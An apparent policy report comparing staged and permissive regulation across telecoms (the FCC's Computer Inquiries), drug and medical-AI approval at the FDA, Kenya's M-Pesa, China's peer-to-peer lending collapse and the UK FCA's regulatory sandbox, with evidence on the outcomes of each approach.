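While the FCC was arguing over cellular licences, it took a very different approach to firms that processed data over telephone lines. It chose not to regulate them, although it could probably have claimed the power to do so. Companies had begun connecting computers by telephone line, and in 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings, known as the Computer Inquiries, to consider whether data-processing firms needed the same regulation as telephone companies. In 1971 it decided that they did not. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, reports that the agency found "ample evidence" of a competitive market and no natural barriers to entering it.

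The FCC's main difficulty was deciding where telephone service ended and data processing began. Cannon (2003) explains in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that the FCC first tried to classify the computers themselves. Computers that ran the telephone network counted as communications, and those that customers used at the ends of the lines counted as data processing. This distinction became difficult to apply as telephone companies used computers more.

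In the second inquiry, which Cannon dates to 1976, the FCC sorted services instead. "Basic" services only carried information from one place to another, and the FCC continued to regulate them. All other services, including those that stored or processed information, were "enhanced", and independent firms could offer them without asking for approval. The third inquiry, in 1985, kept these categories but changed the conditions for telephone companies that wanted to sell enhanced services.

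Under the new categories, the FCC didn't have to understand each new data service or predict whether it would succeed. A firm could start selling an online service over ordinary telephone lines, and the FCC's workload did not grow with the number of firms doing so. By 1999 hundreds of companies offered unlimited dial-up internet access for less than $20 a month.

Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. Oxman agrees, although he was an FCC lawyer and had reason to present the agency's record favourably. Other policies also helped. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for much of the early internet, and the FCC let customers attach their own modems and exempted data firms from some of the charges that long-distance companies paid. It is hard to separate the effects of these policies from those of the basic and enhanced categories,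 but the categories let thousands of services start without individual review, which the cellular licensing process could not have done.

Only firms that did not own the telephone network could sell enhanced services freely. Voice messaging was an enhanced service, so the rules stopped AT&T from building it into its network. The FCC was protecting competition among data firms, but one result was that households waited years for a service only the telephone companies were ready to provide.

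The court order that broke up AT&T also relied on categories, with much worse results. It barred the Bell companies from long-distance and information services unless the court gave permission. Crandall describes a growing backlog of petitions, with companies waiting years for a ruling while the technology changed. Lawyers could argue at length over whether an internet connection was local or long-distance. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that this process had cost more than $1.5 billion since 1984. The Computer Inquiries let an independent firm go ahead if its service fell in the enhanced category, while a Bell company in a similar position had to wait for the court's permission.

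The distinction between basic and enhanced services lasted for decades, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1996 as "telecommunications" and "information" services. It worked well for dial-up access because customers bought the telephone line and the internet service separately, and the telephone company had to carry the call whichever internet provider they chose. With broadband, the company that owned the wire often sold the connection and the internet service together, and the combined product fitted both categories.

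The FCC eventually classified internet access as an information service. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that campaigns for an open internet, this exempted it from the rules against discrimination. The category had protected small data firms from regulation, and it now also covered the owners of the networks those firms depended on.

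## Approving medicines and medical software in stages

The FCC's Computer Inquiries kept the agency's workload down by exempting a class of services from approval. Medicines regulators can rarely do that, because an untested drug or diagnostic program may injure people before anyone notices a problem. They can instead use staged approval, granting narrow or provisional permission first and then widening or ending it as evidence arrives.

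Regulators have used versions of staged approval for drugs, COVID-19 vaccines and medical devices that contain AI. People get the product sooner, but some uncertainty remains after approval. The decision stays sound only if somebody then gathers the missing evidence and the regulator is able and willing to act on it.

### Accelerated approval

A trial that measures whether patients live longer can take many years. In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on the strength of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. For cancer drugs it is often tumour shrinkage. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) describes the process:

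1. The company shows that the drug affects the surrogate, and the FDA judges the effect "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".
2. The FDA approves the drug, with a label that explains what remains uncertain.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients really benefit.
4. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. If they don't, or the company fails to run the trial diligently, the FDA may withdraw it.

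A surrogate can mislead because it predicts benefit but doesn't measure harm. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of Avastin, which at first seemed to delay the growth of advanced breast cancer. Patients who took it did not live longer, partly because the drug caused some deaths.

Confirmatory trials have often been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had trials past their original completion date, four by more than five years. Public insurance programmes spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

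Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that have reached a final outcome have become full approvals. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 31, and 34 had no final outcome. Twelve of the withdrawals followed a finding of no benefit, ten involved concerns about safety or effectiveness, and nine were for lack of confirmatory evidence.

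Conversion does not necessarily mean that a drug prolongs life, because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found longer survival in only 34 of the 102 trials behind the conversions. Trials can miss a survival benefit, though, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. A drug may also improve people's lives without lengthening them. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement.

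### Who gained from earlier access

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what patients gained by not waiting for confirmation. The study covered 90 uses that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, and about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Early access gave these patients roughly 76,000 extra years of life, about five months each on average. But three of the 90 uses accounted for 68 per cent of the gain, and 17 per cent of patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn.

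The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. These estimates rely on a simplified model of survival and count no gain where survival data were missing.

The study also shows why delay after approval matters. When a drug works well, its trial tends to finish quickly, so relatively few patients benefit from early access. A drug that doesn't work can stay on sale for years while its trial continues. For breast cancer, uses with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 36 months for uses without one. Most of the early access therefore went to patients whose drug did not extend their lives.

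Starting the confirmatory trial before approval seems to speed up the final decision. In the survey of conversions by Tibau and colleagues, the median wait for full approval was 2.8 years if the trial was already running and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, so the early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the median time to withdrawal showed a similar gap, at 3.8 and 7.3 years.

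### Aduhelm

The most disputed accelerated approval was for Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The final data then showed slower mental decline in one trial but not in the other. FDA staff spent the next year working through the results with the company. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, lists at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, many of which the agency had not properly recorded.

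In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no and the other was uncertain. The agency's statisticians also opposed approval. In April 2021, after nine months of considering Aduhelm for full approval, senior officials took it to an internal expert council, which responded unfavourably. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in patients' brains. The agency approved Aduhelm on 7 June for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had covered only the early stages.

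According to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the FDA never asked the outside committee to vote on accelerated approval. Three of its members resigned in protest. Officials who supported the decision pointed to the lack of good treatments and to data from the positive trial that linked plaque removal with slower decline.

In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid plaques, after a confirmatory trial showed that it benefited patients. This makes the FDA's reliance on plaques as a surrogate look more reasonable, but it doesn't establish that Aduhelm worked. Medicare had restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in certain trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial that was meant to show, after approval, whether it helped patients, so that was never determined.

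Aduhelm's problems were unusual. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals, including ten chosen because people it interviewed had criticised them, and found comparable problems in only two others. One was eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise it to about 10 per cent of normal. In eteplirsen's trials it stayed below 1 per cent. The head of the drug centre overruled the review team and approved the drug in 2016.

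The FDA later approved three similar drugs, citing eteplirsen. A reviewer of one doubted that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions. Vaughan described the same process at NASA, where damage that engineers had once accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Sarepta, which makes eteplirsen, missed the 2021 date for its confirmatory trial. In November 2025 it published trials of two related drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients who took the drugs and those on placebo was not statistically significant. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company still plans to seek full approval.

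### The powers Congress added in 2022

Before 2022 a company could keep a failed drug on sale by contesting its withdrawal. Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. In October 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing it, but the company demanded a hearing, which took two years to arrange. The drug left the market in April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must now set conditions for the trial, such as a completion date, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing these approvals and a council within the FDA to oversee them.

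FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains that a trial generally counts as under way once it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. Enrolling patients is difficult after approval because those who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to risk receiving a placebo. For some drugs, the agency may require enrolment to be complete before approval.

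The early results are encouraging. Only three companies have ever contested a withdrawal. Avastin's took 11 months and Makena's took 30, but the FDA removed the cancer drug Pepaxto in seven under the new procedure. Withdrawals of cancer uses also rose, from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then. However, most of these were voluntary, and the FDA had started pressing companies before Congress acted, so the law can't be the only cause. Doctors also respond to negative trial results themselves. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which prescriptions fell after a negative trial even though the drug was still on sale for other cancers.

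Even with its new powers, the FDA must still decide what to do when a trial's results are disappointing. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated children improved by 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, which could have been due to chance. The FDA still granted full approval for children who could walk, citing improvements on secondary measures that families valued, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Several patients then died of liver failure. The agency, under new leadership, abruptly demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, then allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk.

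The FDA has also relaxed the rule about early trials when a disease is very rare. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, before the confirmatory trial had enrolled anyone. The company had planned to fund that trial by selling a voucher it would earn from the approval. The trial might never happen if the FDA refuses approval in such a case, but approving the drug means relying on a small company to finish the trial later.

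The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the new council, so that any future case like Aduhelm's would get a second review. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* now lists the recommendation as closed without action in May 2026.

### Rolling review during the COVID-19 pandemic

Accelerated approval lets a company supply some of its evidence later, whereas rolling review reduces the time evidence spends waiting to be read. In an ordinary Swiss application, the company assembles a complete file, the regulator reads it and sends back a single list of questions, and the company answers them. The standard timetable is 540 days. *mRNA vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic*, an account from Pfizer's Swiss affiliate, describes how the regulator dropped this structure in September 2020.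 Companies sent each part of the file when it was ready, and reviewers raised questions as they read. Switzerland authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December.

Similarly, from October 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) read the laboratory and animal data first, then results from human trials and information about manufacturing quality, according to *Overview of approved COVID-19 vaccines in the EU*, a report by two Swedish agencies.

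Developers also overlapped steps they normally take in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech put early safety tests and the large efficacy trial into one study, so they did not have to set up a new one for each stage. Governments paid for doses in advance, which allowed factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government alone committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme. If a vaccine had failed, much of this money would have been lost, but nobody would have received an ineffective vaccine as a result.

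Regulators kept the most important safeguards. They still required randomised trials with tens of thousands of participants, and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data on at least half of them. They gave up long follow-up, but trials of that size were too small to detect very rare side effects anyway. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700 (the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 3 divided by the number of people).

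Regulators therefore had to rely on monitoring after approval to find the rarer problems. Companies sent European regulators monthly safety updates, and the agencies stepped up their own searches for warning signs. Within months, they had linked the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines to a rare clotting disorder, and the mRNA vaccines to heart inflammation, mainly in young men. Regulators added warnings, and several countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to younger adults.

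This was much quicker than most confirmatory drug trials, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Millions of people received the same few products within weeks, health services were watching for side effects, and countries that restricted one vaccine could offer another. A company with an accelerated approval has less reason to finish its confirmatory trial quickly, because a failed trial may end its sales.

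Rolling review also takes a lot of staff time. *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices* draws on interviews with regulators, companies and policy advisers. Companies valued the constant dialogue, but many participants said that agencies had to halt other work to keep up. Many of the EMA's reviewers also had jobs at their national agencies. Some participants found the process inefficient, since reading a file in pieces can take longer than reading it all at once. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* recommends writing rolling review into ordinary EU and US rules. That could work for a few urgent products a year, but if every applicant got rolling review, agencies could no longer keep up by postponing other work.

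### Medical AI that changes after approval

Medical software poses a different problem, because the product may change soon after the regulator approves it. The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 devices that use AI by 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Developers can improve such a device by retraining it on new data. Under the traditional approach, a significant change requires a new application, so a hospital may have to keep using an inferior version while the FDA reviews a better one.

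The agency's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it first outlined in 2019 and set out in final guidance in 2024. When a manufacturer applies for approval, it also describes the updates it expects to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without asking again. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper by a surgeons' society, lists the three parts of a plan:

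- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer may change.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will build and test each change, and what results count as a pass.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). The developers could not use the same patient's data for both training and final testing, so the program could not score well by recognising patients from its training data. They also had to show that the new version was no worse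 than the old one for particular groups of patients.

Suppose an update is tested on 200 people with the disease, 160 men and 40 women. The old version identifies 110 of the men and 30 of the women, and the new one identifies 126 men and 24 women. Overall sensitivity rises from 70 to 75 per cent, but for women it falls from 75 to 60 per cent. The update would meet an overall target but would probably fail a separate test for women. With only 40 women, some of the fall could be due to chance, so the plan also needs to specify how many people from each group the test must include.

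Change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (17 per cent) of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. More than half of these were in radiology. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 reported their sex, so outsiders often can't check whether the original device, let alone an updated version, worked equally well for different groups.

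Updates are much more common than plans. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 45 per cent of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Many of these updates may have been minor fixes that needed neither a plan nor a new application.

The evidence on safety comes mainly from recalls, which may involve correcting a device's software rather than removing it from the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted recalls of 43 out of 903 devices (4.8 per cent), typically a little over a year after authorisation. Manufacturers had reported clinical studies for only 13 of the 43, compared with about half of AI devices in general, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Weak testing before approval may therefore lead to more recalls,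 but 43 devices are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in the types of device. The figures also cannot show whether change control plans make devices safer, because they do not compare devices with and without such plans.

Under a plan, an update is tested before it reaches patients, which is an advantage over accelerated approval. But a program that passes on stored scans may do worse in a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients, and its accuracy may fall as the scanners and patients change. *From Bench to Bedside* describes guidance the FDA proposed in January 2025 on how manufacturers should monitor devices in use and detect such declines.

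For now, regulators depend heavily on hospitals and manufacturers to report problems. Of 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning, 16 per cent described actual harm to someone. Nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on or how many problems went unreported, so regulators cannot use the reports to calculate the rate of harm or tell whether an update has raised it.

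## Financial technology, from mobile money to regulatory sandboxes

Electronic payments and loans are easier to monitor than medical AI, because the firm's own computers record every transaction. A regulator can therefore let a new service start before writing rules for it, provided the regulator sees the records and can act on them. Kenya's central bank took this approach to mobile money in 2007. China's regulators let online lending grow for years with little supervision, and many investors never got their money back. Britain's financial regulator has run small supervised trials of new services since 2016.

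### M-Pesa and the letter of no objection

In 2006 only 19 per cent of Kenyans had a bank account. People working in the cities usually sent money home with a friend or relative, or by bus. The mobile phone company Safaricom proposed M-Pesa, a service that would let them send it by phone. A customer would hand cash to a local agent and receive the same amount in electronic value, which they could send to another phone. The recipient could then exchange it for cash at another agent.

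The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written in close collaboration with the central bank, describes how officials responded when Safaricom approached them in August 2006. The officials wanted to know whether M-Pesa counted as a bank, whether criminals could use it to launder money, and whether the technology was reliable.

The legal question mattered most, because the central bank had no clear authority over firms that moved money but were not banks. Under Kenyan law, a bank takes deposits and lends or invests them at its own risk. The central bank's lawyers concluded in January 2007 that M-Pesa would not be banking in this sense. Customers' money would stay in a pooled trust account at a commercial bank, and the balance would always equal the electronic value in circulation. Safaricom could not lend the money or use it to run its business,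 and customers would earn no interest.

The central bank had drafted a payments law, but parliament gave it low priority. Officials were content to let M-Pesa start first and to apply the law once it passed. Safaricom wanted more certainty, so in February 2007 the acting governor issued a "letter of no objection". Kenyan regulators have used such letters to state formally that a planned activity breaks no existing law, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). This one required Safaricom to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators, and obey existing laws in its dealings with agents and customers. The legal opinion depended on the trust account, which was not among these four conditions.

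M-Pesa opened in March 2007. Customers could move at most 50,000 shillings (about $650) a day. Safaricom sent the central bank monthly figures and sought its approval before adding services such as salary payments. The consultancy that tested M-Pesa's systems had also developed the software, so the technical review was not fully independent.

### The audit and the formal rules

By late 2008 M-Pesa had more than 4 million customers. Banks complained that Safaricom was doing their business without the same regulatory burden. The finance minister, who said he didn't know whether M-Pesa would "end up well," ordered an audit in December.

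Officials were concerned that people were using M-Pesa as a savings account. In a survey of more than 3,000 users, 21 per cent said they stored money in it. But only 60,000 of 4 million accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days, and these held an average of 1,468 shillings (about $19), or little more than $1 million in total. Counting inactive accounts would have missed savings in accounts that people also used for payments, but it suggested that few people were leaving large sums untouched.

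The central bank publicly defended its decision in January 2009 and added checks on stored balances and complaints to its routine supervision. Zain, a rival phone company, said the bank had unfairly favoured Safaricom. Zain was still waiting for permission to launch its own new service because officials were not yet satisfied that it was safe. When a regulator decides case by case, without published rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a difference in treatment is justified.

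Kenya passed a National Payment System Act in 2011 and issued detailed regulations in 2014, seven years after M-Pesa began. By then, much more money was at stake. M-Pesa moved 167 billion shillings in all of 2008, less than 1 per cent of the value passing through the main interbank system. In March 2014 alone, Kenyans moved 192.6 billion shillings by mobile money (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014, *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*).

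### What mobile money did for Kenyans

By 2017, 72.9 per cent of Kenyans over 15 had a mobile money account, according to World Bank figures in BFA Global's *Fintech Regulation in Kenya* (2021). Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, 2 per cent of Kenyan households. The benefits were larger for households headed by women. Families with M-Pesa seemed to save more and cope better with financial shocks, and some women moved from farming into business.

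The national totals are extrapolations, and MIT News reported that it was unclear exactly why M-Pesa had these effects. *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development*, by Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, disputes the findings. According to Phenomenal World's *Eye Machine*, their criticism is largely about what the study left out, including the closure of nearly half of the very small businesses that people had opened with M-Pesa. A more sympathetic review, *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, calls the research careful but warns against relying on a single study from one country. Even if the true effect was much smaller, refusing M-Pesa permission in 2007 would probably have been a harmful false refusal, because so many people chose to use it.

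### Peer-to-peer lending in China

In peer-to-peer lending, a website, called a platform, matches people who have money to lend with individuals or small firms that want to borrow. The platform only provides information, and the lender bears the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. Chinese platforms started in 2007. They offered lenders far more interest than banks did and charged borrowers less than other private lenders did. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, reports that annual lending grew from $5.5 billion in 2013 to $328 billion in 2017.

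As competition increased after 2012, platforms began promising to repay lenders' original investment even if the borrower defaulted. By 2016 almost all of them did. This made them "shadow banks", which take on the risks of banking without the regulation. They paid for defaults from reserve funds, many of which were too small. Suppose a platform guarantees 1 billion yuan of loans and holds 30 million in reserve. It can cover losses of 3 per cent, but at 5 per cent it is 20 million yuan short. Lenders who suspect a shortfall have good reason to withdraw before everyone else, and their withdrawals can bring down the platform.

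Some platforms were frauds. Ezubao collapsed in December 2015, owing 38 billion yuan to 895,000 lenders. Huang counts 6,292 platform closures. In 1,219 of them (19 per cent) the owners ran off, and regulators investigated another 397 for possible fraud, such as inventing borrowers or paying old investors with new investors' money. Many other closures were ordinary business failures.

The authorities began a clean-up in 2016. Rules issued that August banned platforms from guaranteeing loans, limited how much each borrower could owe, and required banks to hold customers' money. The number of working platforms fell from more than 3,600 in November 2015 to 427 by October 2019, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End* (2019). But outstanding loans kept growing until late 2017, when they peaked at 1.3 trillion yuan. Between June and August 2018, ten platforms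 collapsed, each with more than 1 billion yuan in unpaid loans.

In late 2019 the Chinese government told the remaining peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms to become small-loan companies within two years, according to the South China Morning Post's *P2P*. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reports that none was left by mid-November 2020. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reports that police had recovered about a tenth of that by February 2021.

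Closing the whole sector may also have removed some sound businesses. He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that platforms were less likely to fail if they were large, had publicly listed companies as major shareholders, or disclosed more information. Peer-to-peer lending survived in the United States and Britain, where a few platforms dominated the market and did not guarantee loans.

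### Why waiting worked in Kenya and failed in China

Kenyan customers had less to lose than those in China because M-Pesa capped their payments and kept their money in trust. Each new loan in China increased the amount a lending platform had guaranteed. The 2016 Chinese rules addressed these risks, but by then the lending market was more than thirty times larger than in 2013.

M-Pesa was also easier to watch. Kenyan officials dealt with one well-known company, met its managers regularly and could see from its monthly figures how fast it was growing. Chinese regulators faced thousands of platforms, which Huang argues made fraud easier. Even the number of people involved is uncertain, with Huang putting it at over 4 million lenders and borrowers, while Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) gives 50 million investors.

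Kenya's central bank had weak legal powers to stop M-Pesa, but it had practical influence. Safaricom needed its goodwill to add services, and the telecoms regulator that licensed the company deferred to the central bank on financial questions. If M-Pesa had closed, the trustees should have been able to repay customers. In China, officials who closed a platform often discovered that the money was gone, which may have made them reluctant to act early. Their attention seems to have mattered, because He and Li found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off just before major political events.

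These are only two cases, and lending is riskier than moving money, so Chinese regulators would have had a harder job even with monthly figures and a single firm to watch. Still, they could have required bank custody of customers' money earlier. Huang also suggests that a regulator that can't expand its staff quickly should make it harder for new platforms to enter. This would keep the number of firms within its review capacity, although it would also protect existing firms from competition.

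### How the UK sandbox works

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and markets. In 2016 it opened the first regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test new products on real customers, within limits and under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox deliberately creates some of the conditions that Kenya's central bank reached by negotiation. It is also a form of staged approval, similar to those used in medicine.

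The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the current process:

1. **Application.** The firm must show that its product is genuinely new, benefits consumers and needs the FCA's support. It also needs a testing plan. Staff make a first check within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials aims to decide within another 8 to 12.
2. **Restricted permission.** An unlicensed firm applies for an authorisation that covers only the agreed test.
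3. **Testing.** The firm usually tests for about six months, with a case officer as its main contact.
4. **Exit.** The firm reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions removed.

The FCA can also waive some of its own rules for a test or promise not to take disciplinary action. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator cannot waive national law, and its promise does not limit what a firm may owe its customers. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that commentators disagree about whether regulators should relax rules at all. It also credits financial sandboxes with inspiring those in the EU's AI law.

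Every firm in the FCA's sandbox must have a plan for closing its test early with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product. The *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (FCA, 2017) describes firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad and had to promise full refunds if the money was lost. For automated investment advice, a qualified adviser might check the recommendations.

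In the first two rounds of the FCA's regulatory sandbox, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those ran tests. About a third of the firms that tested in the first round changed their business model substantially before a wider launch. One firm in the first year used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. The FCA presented these results as early signs of success. They show that firms learned from the tests, but give little evidence of whether the FCA spotted dangerous products.

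### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied 56 start-ups that entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. They compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, using a model that works roughly like this:

Capital raised in a quarter = firm's usual level + effect of the quarter + effect of entering the sandbox

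The FCA had accepted all of these firms, so the comparison is fairer than one with start-ups in general. Firms raised about 15 per cent more after entry. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 per cent. The effect on capital began in the first quarter after entry and faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and found almost the same increases.

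The 15 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the other main result, that firms were 50 per cent more likely to raise money. Such firms should raise about 50 per cent more on average, unless their deals become smaller. Other statistical methods also found an increase, so it is more certain that funding rose than by how much.

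*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020, revised 2023) found that smaller and younger firms gained most from entering the sandbox, and that firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. The paper concludes that acceptance reassured investors and that case officers made the rules easier for firms to understand. The revised version also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

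Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found instead that sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but no better after taking part than before. This suggests that the sandbox attracted or selected stronger firms without improving them. However, the fundraising analysis used only 38 pairs of firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

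None of this research measured harm to consumers, and investors may fund a product that makes money at its customers' expense. Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to assess effects on consumers or financial stability. They also did not examine whether the FCA's later decisions improved, for example because tests helped it refuse unsafe products or write better rules.

### Criticisms and replies

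Sandbox tests are too small to detect many harms. If 500 customers try a product and none loses money through a fault, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 people in a million. A six-month test is also too short to show whether borrowers will repay longer loans. A small trial would probably have missed the main weakness of the Chinese platforms, which could look healthy as long as new money kept arriving. Defenders can reply that a test is only the first check, since firms remain under ordinary supervision afterwards. But that supervision makes up for the limits of the test only if supervisors keep looking for problems the test could not have found.

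Choosing which firms enter a sandbox may also distort competition. Cornelli and colleagues cite a warning in the *Financial Times* about an uneven playing field, and the fear of Hester Peirce, a US securities commissioner, that regulators would become gatekeepers to innovation. Hellmann and colleagues found some evidence against this. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry, and those outside the sandbox raised more money. The industry may have been growing anyway, but there was no sign that the sandbox shut out competitors.

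The FCA may also come to promote the firms it regulates. Its priorities include supporting economic growth, and in 2017 it counted investment in sandbox firms as a sign of success. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* uses the funding results to advertise the UK's approach. The FCA now discourages applications from firms that want its endorsement, but Cornelli and colleagues' results suggest that investors still treat acceptance into the sandbox as an endorsement.

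A regulator that has publicly supported a firm might find it harder to refuse it full authorisation later. The FCA reported in 2017 that most firms with restricted authorisation had later received full authorisation. This could mean that testing prepared them well or that officials had become too lenient. To find out which, researchers could compare sandbox firms with similar firms that took the ordinary route, looking at later complaints, compensation payments and enforcement action.

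### Testing AI in finance

Demand for the sandbox rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, but the FCA did not accept more firms, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
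| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some recent applications may still be awaiting a decision. The FCA's *Theme 4* attributes the latest fall in the acceptance rate to the increase in applications and to firms using the FCA's other support services. The FCA most often refused firms because they did not need its support or because their product was not new enough. Limited staff may also have contributed, but the figures can't show how many good applications the FCA turned away.

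About 31 per cent of the 2025 applications to the sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. One firm, Count Finance, used the sandbox to test an app that gives fully automated financial advice. The FCA says the test examined the firm's internal controls and the accuracy of the advice, but does not report how often the advice was wrong.

The FCA has created separate schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data, computing power and software to develop AI products before trying them on the market. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms. AI Live Testing covers products that firms are ready to use. Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest and Monzo, and eight joined the second in April 2026, including Barclays and UBS (FCA (2026)). Their projects include AI agents that make payments and systems that detect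 money laundering. A specialist company, Advai, helps with the technical assessment.

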